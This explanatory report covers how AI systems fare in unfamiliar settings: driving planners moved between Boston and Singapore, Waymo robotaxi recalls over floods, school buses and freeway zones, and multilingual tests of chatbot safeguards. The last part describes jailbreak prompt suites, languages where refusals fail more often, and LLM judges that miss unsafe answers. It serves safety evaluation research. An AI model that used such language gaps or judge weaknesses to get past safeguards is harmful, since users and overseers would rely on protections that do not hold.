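CityGen, from Qian and colleagues' paper of the same name, generates pictures of Singapore scenes in the visual style of Boston. It keeps the road layout and the positions of other vehicles, so the existing labels still apply. Training on these pictures first reduced the planner's L2 in Boston from 1.045 to 0.984 m and raised the mapping score from 43.5 to 50.8, still far below 76.0. Most of the drop in mapping score therefore seems to come from something other than the city's look, perhaps its road layout, though flaws in the generated pictures could also explain it. The collision rate fell to 0.350%, lower than the 0.373% of the planner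 trained on real data from both cities, but simple image enhancement reached 0.353%, and differences this small may well be noise.

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) built a library of typical driving situations, each paired with a path from human driving data. Given a new scene, their system measures how closely the scene resembles the situations in the library, blends the matching paths, and estimates how uncertain the result is. The blended paths can then replace human paths when retraining a planner in a city where the human paths haven't been processed yet. The table gives their L2 and collision rate results for SparseDrive.

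| Data from the new city | Method | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 1.014 m, 0.241% |
| None | RoCA | 0.791 m, 0.154% | 0.886 m, 0.156% |
| Images only | RoCA | 0.711 m, 0.132% | 0.688 m, 0.115% |
| Images and human paths | Ordinary retraining | 0.544 m, 0.114% | 0.671 m, 0.122% |
| Images and human paths | RoCA | 0.492 m, 0.096% | 0.511 m, 0.104% |

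(The first row differs from Fang and colleagues' results for the same planner. Training and scoring vary between studies, so only comparisons within a study mean much.)

With images alone, RoCA achieved roughly half of the L2 improvement in Singapore that it achieved with human paths, and about two thirds in Boston. Even a small amount of local human driving data helped a lot. When the system selected the 5% of the new city's samples that it was most uncertain about and retrained on those with their human paths, L2 fell to 0.673 m in Singapore and 0.617 m in Boston.

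Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used no local recordings. Their method, NOMAD, needs a lane-level map of the new city and a few general facts such as speed limits and traffic density. It takes a planner trained to imitate Boston drivers and puts it in a simulation of Singapore's streets, where copies of the planner drive all the vehicles. A copy earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A further penalty for straying too far from what the Boston planner would have done keeps its driving reasonably humanlike.

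Unlike the nuScenes tests, this one lets the planner control the car, so its mistakes can build up. In nine-second scenarios in Singapore, the original Boston planner reached its goal 42% of the time. After practising on the Singapore map, it succeeded 87% to 94% of the time, depending on how Wang, Rahmani and colleagues balanced success against resemblance to human driving. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The car left the road in 0.9% of attempts, down from 36.0%, and collided with something in 0.7%, down from 3.9%.

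Only part of the rise from 42% to around 90% reflects the difference between the two cities. A planner that learned by imitating drivers in Singapore itself, from 3,200 scenarios, succeeded just 55% of the time, so about 13 points of the Boston planner's shortfall came from learning in the wrong city. Much of the rest came from imitation being a weak way to learn from so few examples, wherever they were recorded. The local map still mattered, because the same kind of practice on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore. The success rates are also a poor guide to how NOMAD compares with people, because the human drivers' own paths reached the goal only 88% of the time once the researchers converted them into the coarse steps that the simulator allows.

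In one example from the simulation, a planner trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, stayed on the left in Boston, drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on within four seconds. After practising on the Boston map, it kept to the right and every car in the scene reached its goal.

RoCA and NOMAD address different parts of the problem, and their scores aren't comparable. RoCA works from camera images, so it can help a planner that misreads unfamiliar streets, but it has been tested only on replayed recordings. NOMAD's simulated cars receive the positions of nearby vehicles and lanes without using cameras or LiDAR. It can train a planner to drive on the correct side of the road, but it wouldn't help a detector whose size estimates are fitted to German cars. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues add that a map can't capture local driving customs, and that their results don't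 mean the planners are ready for real roads.

All of these planners are research models, and the researchers deliberately withheld a city from them. Commercial developers have far more data, and Wang, Rahmani and colleagues report that these developers currently record human driving in a new city and retrain on it before deploying there. Waymo has begun to do this in Tokyo.

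## Waymo's robotaxis in new cities

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Some of those reports are detailed enough to check whether a car failed because it was in an unfamiliar place.

### Deciding where and when a car may drive

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. SAE International, the engineering body whose terms the industry uses, says these include weather, geography, time of day and the type of road and traffic. An ODD might cover one part of a city, at any hour, on streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, in rain but not in snow. A post by Waymo (2019) on bad weather opens with an employee's father-in-law, who taught his children not to drive on ice.

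In the United States, Waymo writes its own ODD, though a state can narrow it, as California did in November 2026 when it barred the company from freeways. To start service in a new city, Waymo typically has people drive its cars to map the streets. It then tests the software with a specialist behind the wheel, then with the driver's seat empty, and then opens the service to the public a few riders at a time.

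Waymo has expanded gradually in San Antonio, Texas. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that service began in February 2026 across 60 square miles of the city. Rides to the airport followed in April. In September, Waymo still had only a few dozen cars there and a waiting list for riders, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

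A robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, can include rain without giving any useful guidance on flash floods. Forecasters can predict rain and sensors can measure it, but whether a particular stretch of road floods also depends on the drains, the slope and how much rain has fallen uphill. Two streets a few hundred metres apart can have the same rainfall while only one of them is under water. A car can therefore be within the weather limits of its ODD and still face a flooded road that no car should enter.

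Waymo opened its first public service in Phoenix, and San Francisco and Los Angeles were also among its early cities. By May 2026 it was selling rides in 11 US cities (TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and by mid-November it was 15. Waymo also expanded its existing service areas. In a single week in October, it made additions four times the size of San Antonio's original area (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Abroad, Waymo was making preparations in Tokyo and, as of May, still hoped to open in London by the end of the year.

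Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) says that the company had studied the effects of weather on its cars since its earliest days as a Google project. San Francisco has fog and winter storms, and some of its streets flood. But sudden, deep floods on fast roads are more common in parts of Texas and the Southeast than in Phoenix.

### The floods in San Antonio and Atlanta

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, says that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Earlier that month, another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city, according to Texas Public Radio (2026).

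Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet at the time. No car had to visit a garage, because Waymo owns them all and can change their software and operating limits remotely. On the day of the accident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation." The change excluded additional conditions, which Waymo had approved until that day, in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road.

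Waymo left the filing's space for the cause of the defect blank. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the accident to the lack of a rule making the car stop for water in its path. That explanation fits what the car did, but it goes further than what Waymo told the regulator.

Lack of warning is a less likely explanation. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo had paused its San Francisco service because of such a warning on Christmas Day 2025, according to *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025). This is weak evidence that Waymo took a precaution at home and neglected it in Texas. The warnings may not have covered that road at that hour, and since the car was empty, Waymo may already have stopped taking passengers.

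On 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. Waymo uses those alerts to decide when to restrict its cars, so the new limits depended on accurate and timely alerts. Without one, a car could leave its ODD with no signal that it had done so. The limits applied to higher-speed roads, so they may not have covered that street even if an alert had come in time.

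Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio was already closed to riders. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was responsible in the short term but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather. He expected Waymo to need more simulation and more data on floods, probably from a lot of driving with a person in control.

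Waymo promised a final remedy in its recall report, and in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report. When Waymo reopened to riders in San Antonio in September, it said its alerts now reacted faster to changing weather and its cars were better at detecting floodwater and adjusting their route. It is unclear whether those updates are the final remedy. Better detection alone would not have saved the first car, which had detected the water. Waymo opened the San Antonio service to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

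The next serious flood was in San Francisco. On 18 November, water came up through manholes on Oak Street, and a Waymo car stopped in front of it, blocking one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a passenger whose car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it kept reaching flooded streets. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but it did not pause service until about 11 a.m., after cars had begun to stall. Five days later, it paused Bay Area service before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

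By stopping, these cars made the opposite mistake from the car in San Antonio. Stopping is usually safer than driving into deep water, but on Oak Street it left other drivers to go around the cars through deeper water, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A flood test that counted only cars entering the water would have recorded no Waymo failures that morning.

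### How much of the flood failure unfamiliarity explains

The rate at which cars drive into floods in city $s$ is the product of two things:

$$f_s = r_s \times p_s$$

Here $r_s$ is how often, per mile, a car meets water too deep to cross, and $p_s$ is the chance that it then drives in. San Antonio certainly has a higher $r_s$ than Phoenix, but it is much less certain that its $p_s$ is higher, because Waymo's filing describes a defect in the whole fleet. The same car might well have driven into equally deep water on a fast road in California.

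That makes the flood case different from that of the German car detector, which misjudged American cars because it had learned the wrong sizes. Waymo's software may have handled floods no worse in Texas than elsewhere, but it had to handle them more often there.

A fault that stays hidden in one city can show up in another simply because cars there meet the situation that triggers it more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car drives into half of the deep floods it meets, and that it meets one every 20 million miles in a dry city and one every million miles in a wet city. Over 10 million miles in the dry city, the expected number of failures is 0.25, and the chance of none is $e^{-0.25}$, or about 78%. Over the same distance in the wet city, the expected number is 5, and the chance of none is $e^{-5}$, or less than 1%. A developer in the dry city could therefore have an excellent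 record over millions of miles and still know almost nothing about how its cars handle floods.

The scope of the recall is consistent with this, since it covers systems produced since March 2022 rather than one faulty software release. The weakness may therefore have existed for four years before a car ended up in a creek. The dates don't prove that it did, because a company may also draw a recall broadly to be safe.

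Waymo could have found the fault without operating in San Antonio. Putting a car in front of deep water on a test track or in a simulation measures $p_s$ without waiting for a storm. The filing doesn't describe Waymo's earlier tests. They may have left out deep water on fast roads, which would be a coverage gap, or they may have included it and engineers judged slowing down to be good enough. Unfamiliar surroundings may explain why the problem went unnoticed for so long, but they don't explain why a car that had detected a flood would continue into it.

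### School buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In the United States, traffic generally has to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Both cities were fairly new to Waymo, but that does not prove that the cars passed the buses because the software had not learned how to behave around buses in those cities.

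NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a different explanation: the cars did stop, or begin to stop, but then moved off too early. Waymo had designed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

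Waymo sent the release to most of its fleet in mid-September. In the first known failure, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

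The timing is strong evidence that unfamiliarity didn't trigger the failures. They followed a software change in August, while Austin's buses and streets stayed the same.

The filing names no city, and its explanation of the fault doesn't depend on location, so the same release would have had the same fault in Phoenix or San Francisco. Cities may still have differed in how often the fault appeared and how often anyone noticed it. Cars have more chances to fail in a district with many school buses, and cameras on those buses lead to more citations for the same number of failures. ABC News refers to a federal investigation of incidents recorded by school bus cameras. The software may therefore have been faulty everywhere, with the fault happening to be noticed outside Waymo's home cities.

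The release may not explain every incident. Waymo's engineers were investigating an increase in how often cars passed school buses, which suggests that some had done so before. The November update also improved the cars' behaviour around buses in other ways, and NHTSA's investigation was still open the following May. Unfamiliarity might have contributed to the remaining incidents, but it can't explain the sudden rise.

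### Failures on home ground

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road, adding to the gridlock. Waymo had been running cars in San Francisco for years, had mapped the streets thoroughly, and has its headquarters less than an hour away.

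The San Francisco Chronicle, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that 1,600 cars stalled because they needed a "confirmation check" from a human operator before crossing a junction where the traffic lights were out. Hundreds of requests arrived at once and overwhelmed the system.

A test with one car would probably not have revealed this. To use invented numbers, if a check takes an operator one minute, a single car at a dark junction waits a minute and drives on, which looks like sensible caution. But if 1,000 cars each reach a dark junction every ten minutes and 30 operators are on duty, the cars send 100 requests a minute and the operators clear only 30. The queue grows by 70 cars in the first minute and keeps growing until much of the fleet is waiting. The failure depends on the ratio of cars to operators, so it gets worse as the company adds cars without adding enough operators.

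The tests probably had a coverage gap, because they evidently didn't prepare the fleet for a power cut on this scale. But this wasn't a transfer gap between cities, since the cars failed in one of the places Waymo knew best. Treating a citywide power cut as an unfamiliar setting would make the term "home-turf bias" too broad to explain anything, because if every rare event counted as a setting, every surprise would be an instance of the bias.

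Freeway construction zones are harder to classify. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) places several of the incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix, two of the cities Waymo has served longest. But in both cities, Waymo had offered rides on ordinary streets for years before offering them on freeways, so it could know a city well and still be unfamiliar with its freeways.

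Even so, familiarity did not solve the problem quickly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the remedy made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

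California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

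The filings for the floods, the school buses and the construction zones all involve faults in how the cars acted on what they detected. The flood car detected the water and the school-bus cars responded to the bus, but they then did the wrong thing. The construction-zone remedy had to correct the cars' priorities as well as their ability to recognise a closure. More recordings from a new city would help with a detector that was trained without examples of the local cars. They would do less for software that recognises a hazard but gives it too little weight, unless engineers also use them to test how the car responds.

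### What Waymo's crash record can show about new cities

None of this means that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo reports that, over the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, they have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury. These figures cover the whole fleet and depend on an estimate of how often people would have crashed over the same distance.

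A fair benchmark for robotaxis has to cover the same types of road they drive on, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. It also has to allow for minor crashes that people never report. Underreporting is less of a problem for serious crashes, which police usually record.

The ODD creates a harder problem with weather. When Waymo pauses service in a storm, its record omits the most dangerous miles, while people keep driving and crashing. If the human benchmark includes those crashes, Waymo looks safer by comparison than it should.

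The possible size of this effect is easy to estimate. Waymo cites a US Department of Transportation figure that weather contributes to 21% of crashes. Take the extreme case, in which Waymo's cars never drive in any such weather but the benchmark includes all of it. Removing those crashes would cut the human rate by at most 21%, to 0.79 of its original value. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.18 of the original human rate, so its advantage would become

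$$1 - \frac{0.18}{0.79} \approx 0.77,$$

or 77% instead of 82%. The true correction should be smaller, because Waymo's cars do drive in rain. The national figure may not suit Waymo's cities, and it covers all crashes, not only those with injuries. But avoiding storms can't plausibly account for most of the reported advantage.

The fleet-wide figure is much less informative about whether safety has travelled to new cities. It is an average over all the miles, so the cities with the most driving dominate it. Suppose that long-served cities account for 95% of the miles and have 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and that human drivers crash equally often everywhere. If new cities make up the other 5% and have only 25% fewer, the overall reduction is

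$$0.95 \times 85\% + 0.05 \times 25\% = 82\%.$$

The real split may be very different, but the headline figure would be the same. Reporting a separate rate for each city, alongside a local benchmark, would remove the ambiguity once enough miles had been driven in each.

Robotaxis in a newly opened city haven't driven enough miles to show whether they are safer than human drivers there. Waymo's San Antonio service had been open for about eight weeks when a flood swept away one of its cars. If 40 cars each drove 150 miles a day, they covered about 336,000 miles in that time. At an assumed rate of four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 1.3 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about a quarter of the time. Two months without an injury crash would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars were safer than people in San Antonio.

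Tracking injury rates in every new city would also not have revealed most of the failures described here, however many miles Waymo had driven. The car that ended up in Salado Creek was empty. The school-bus fault caused no known collision, and the cars that stalled in the power cut were a problem because they didn't move.

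## Chatbot safeguards in English and in other languages

Waymo opens in one city at a time, but a chatbot can take questions in dozens of languages from the day it launches, whether or not its developer has tested its safeguards in those languages. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a chatbot decline harmful requests, and ones that work in English may fail more often in Swahili.

### How much testing happens outside English

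*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Most of this research was about English, and the imbalance was growing. Other languages got little attention, even those with plenty of digital text. The review covers only published research, so it can't show how much private testing developers do.

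A large test suite can still cover few languages. The M-ALERT test suite has 75,000 prompts but covers only five languages, all European and rich in digital text (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, 2026). Coverage is thinner for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing AI. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found few safety benchmarks for African languages.

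### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

A simple failure rate doesn't separate the possible reasons why a chatbot gives a harmful answer in a language such as Bengali. The chatbot's safeguards may be weak in every language, or most chatbots may answer that request. Bengali may be hard for chatbots in general, or that particular request may come across differently in Bengali.

Zhang and colleagues separated them using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. In their version, the test-takers are language models and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The chance that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

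$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The other terms are:

- $\theta_j$, the model's general robustness
- $\delta_{jL}$, how much more or less robust that model is in language $L$ than in English
- $\beta_i$, how difficult the prompt is to handle safely in English
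- $\gamma_L$, the difficulty that the language adds for every model and every prompt
- $\tau_{iL}$, any further difficulty that this prompt has in this language
- $\alpha_i$, how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones

English is the reference point, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero there.

In an invented case, $\alpha$ is 1, the model's robustness is 2 and the prompt's difficulty is 0, so the model responds safely 88% of the time in English. If Bengali adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the rate falls to 82%. If this particular prompt is another 2 units harder in Bengali, the rate falls to 38%. A developer who saw only the 88% and the 38% might order more general safety training in Bengali, even though most of the drop comes from the added difficulty specific to this prompt.

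The equation also shows why percentages can mislead. One extra unit of difficulty lowers a very robust model from 98% safe to 95%, but a weaker model from 73% to 50%. The weaker model's gap between languages looks eight times as large, although the language added the same difficulty for both.

Estimating $\gamma$ and $\tau$ separately is difficult. If every prompt were one unit harder in Swahili, the equation would fit equally well with a $\gamma$ of 1 or with a $\tau$ of 1 for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. They also kept the other values of $\tau$ near zero unless the data strongly supported other values.

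But they had to pick the anchors before they had a common scale for judging which prompts were stable. They tried the procedure on simulated data resembling their own, in which between 10% and 50% of prompts really did differ between languages. Between 2.5% and 27% of the anchors it picked were such prompts. That is much better than picking at random, but it still doesn't fully separate the difficulty of a language from the difficulty of a prompt.

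### Whether English was always the safest language

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at four settings for how random the answers are, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded them as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers in place of a person.

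Most of the models were small or cheap versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

| Model family | Unsafe answers, all languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini (Google) | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok (xAI) | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
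| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of attempts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research predicts.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of Grok's answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, and leaving those out changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. Incomprehension therefore probably doesn't explain why Grok looked safer in Javanese, whereas Gaikwad's test model looked safer in Yoruba because it couldn't write the lyrics.

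It is also possible that prompts written in English work best in English. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the pattern returned on XSafety, a suite with machine-translated prompts, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. The earlier suite also had 22 such configurations, but on XSafety eight GPT configurations replaced eight Grok ones. Together, the two suites are good evidence that English isn't reliably the safest language, but much weaker evidence about which models are the exceptions.

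English was even the least safe language when Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations. Grok probably accounts for much of that, since it makes up over a quarter of the configurations and has by far the highest failure rates. The pooled average is a poor guide to what the average user encounters, because it weights models by how many configurations were tested, not by how much people use them. Grok counts four times as much as DeepSeek because the study included four times as many Grok configurations.

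These results also differ from the crossover in face recognition, because the developer's location doesn't predict the language in which these safeguards are weakest. xAI is American and DeepSeek is Chinese, yet English was the weakest language for both on MultiJail. OpenAI is also American, and its models had the opposite tendency.

Even after allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. Both are low-resource languages. In the other seven languages, the figure was between 17% and 27%.

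Models also gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt more often in low-resource languages. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer three times in ten, testing it only once will miss the problem 70% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the equation on a language they had left out. It reached an AUROC of 0.875, meaning that it gave a random safe response a higher predicted chance of being safe than a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time. Testing in the missing language is still necessary, because AUROC measures only the ranking. If the new language made every prompt harder to answer safely by the same amount, the ranking could stay just as good while the predicted failure rate was far too low.

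### Mistranslated prompts and foreign concepts

Some of the apparent failures came from faulty translations in the test. Native speakers rated all 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 of the translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable faults in another 66, which together make up 11% of the prompts.

Mistranslating a harmful prompt into a harmless one makes a chatbot look more dangerous than it is. The Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car was about warming one up, and a Chinese prompt meant to be about drugging someone's drink was about secretly drinking it. Only 43% of the configurations' responses to the Bengali car question counted as safe, presumably because many configurations answered the harmless question they had received.

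Across all prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. Its effect was concentrated in the extreme values. A single question, about hot-wiring, accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of $\tau$, each in a different language. Mistranslation may not explain all seven, because the speakers did not identify the Thai version as a severe mistranslation, yet its gap was almost as large as that of the Bengali version.

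That sentence also affects one of the study's broader findings. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences, rather than in more abstract harms such as discrimination. Theft ranks first, with an average $\tau$ of 4.02 over its 18 entries among the 100 largest gaps. Without the seven hot-wiring entries, the average for theft drops to about 2.1, slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination. Weapons offences still average 2.70, so the pattern still partly holds.

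An accurately translated prompt can still mean something different to its readers. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a request for a person's Social Security number, an American identifier with no direct equivalent in many countries. In five of the 12, the request had lost some of its threat or specificity, or had become oddly formal or casual. Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible contributor to the largest gaps, and 30 prompts can't support a much stronger claim.

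The English originals had problems too. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as mostly harmless on their face. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and a chatbot would fail the user by refusing to answer.

### The joint test led by Singapore

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a test of whether and how results change with the language used. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

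*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (trying to get a model past its safeguards). An LLM judge graded the answers of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people who knew each language then checked the grades. If a person disagreed with the LLM judge, the human grade counted.

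On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but all were within roughly 10–15% of the English figure. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Vij and colleagues found that English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model's English answers were acceptable about 8 percentage points less often than its answers in the best other language, and the other model's were acceptable about 14 points less often. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates its disadvantage, but Vij and colleagues also describe English as weaker on privacy generally.

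Equal averages can also hide differences between individual answers. In Cantonese, the models gave unacceptable answers about as often as in English, but not always to the same prompts. They were as likely to fail only in Cantonese as only in English. A chatbot could therefore have the same overall score in two languages while some of its safeguards worked in just one of them. (The Cantonese test left out crime and jailbreaking, so it says nothing about those.)

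The institutes also had to decide whose law applied. The Cantonese prompts used Hong Kong's dialect and culture, but the graders applied the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested respect for copyright with T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping with the request was not a violation there.

Vij and colleagues call their results indicative. They used two models that are now old, mostly graded a single run in each language, and had few people to check the grades. The test is more useful as evidence about the judge.

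### How a weak judge hides a failure a second time

The LLM judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. Japanese has far more digital text than Swahili, so developers can't assume a judge will be reliable in a language just because it has a lot of digital text. In Japanese, the disagreement was larger than the differences between languages that the test was meant to measure.

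Most often, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one case, someone who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model recommended consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted this because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader thought it encouraged the test. People could reasonably disagree about that answer, and graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again, so not every disagreement is the judge's error.

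The first way to miss a failure in another language is not to test in it. A weak judge can hide the same failure again after the developer has added the language to the test suite. Let $f$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $m$ the share of those that the judge misses, and $a$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks unsafe. The reported failure rate is

$$F_{\text{reported}} = f(1-m) + (1-f)\,a.$$

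Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives unsafe answers 5% of the time in English and 15% of the time in Telugu. The judge never flags a safe answer, but it misses 10% of the unsafe answers in English and 70% in Telugu. The reported rate of unsafe answers is then $5\% \times 0.9 = 4.5\%$ in English and $15\% \times 0.3 = 4.5\%$ in Telugu. The reported rates are the same even though the chatbot is three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in Telugu.

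In one respect this is worse than an ordinary gap in test coverage, because the developer has a result that seems to rule the problem out. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, and scoring each language separately would still give 4.5% for both.

A small human check can reveal the error. In this example, Telugu speakers who read 100 Telugu answers that the judge had passed would find about 11 unsafe ones on average. English speakers reading 100 passed English answers would usually find none or one. The check has to include passed answers because reading only the answers the judge flagged can't uncover the unsafe ones it missed.

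Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against people, who agreed with it on 93% to 97% of 300 answers. But native speakers read the answers only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other non-English languages, the graders relied on Google Translate. The judge and the graders agreed on all the Swahili answers, but there were only 30, and the graders read them in translation. A Swahili speaker might have noticed things that the translation lost.

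The choice of judge also affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues compared three LLM judges on the same 9,450 answers, the judges disagreed more often in Javanese (16.0%) than in English (9.5%). On those answers, replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge raised the measured failure rate of GPT-4o mini from 6.6% to 9.7%.

### Safety signals in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tried to avoid unreliable judges by examining the models' internals. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then wrote a second version of each as people in their community would phrase it.

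A language model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, which changes as the prompt passes through the model's layers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and for safe ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result, $r^{\text{en}}$, is the direction in which harmful English prompts differ from safe ones, and earlier research links such a direction to refusals. They calculated the same difference for each African language, $r^{\ell}$, and measured how much of it pointed the English way:

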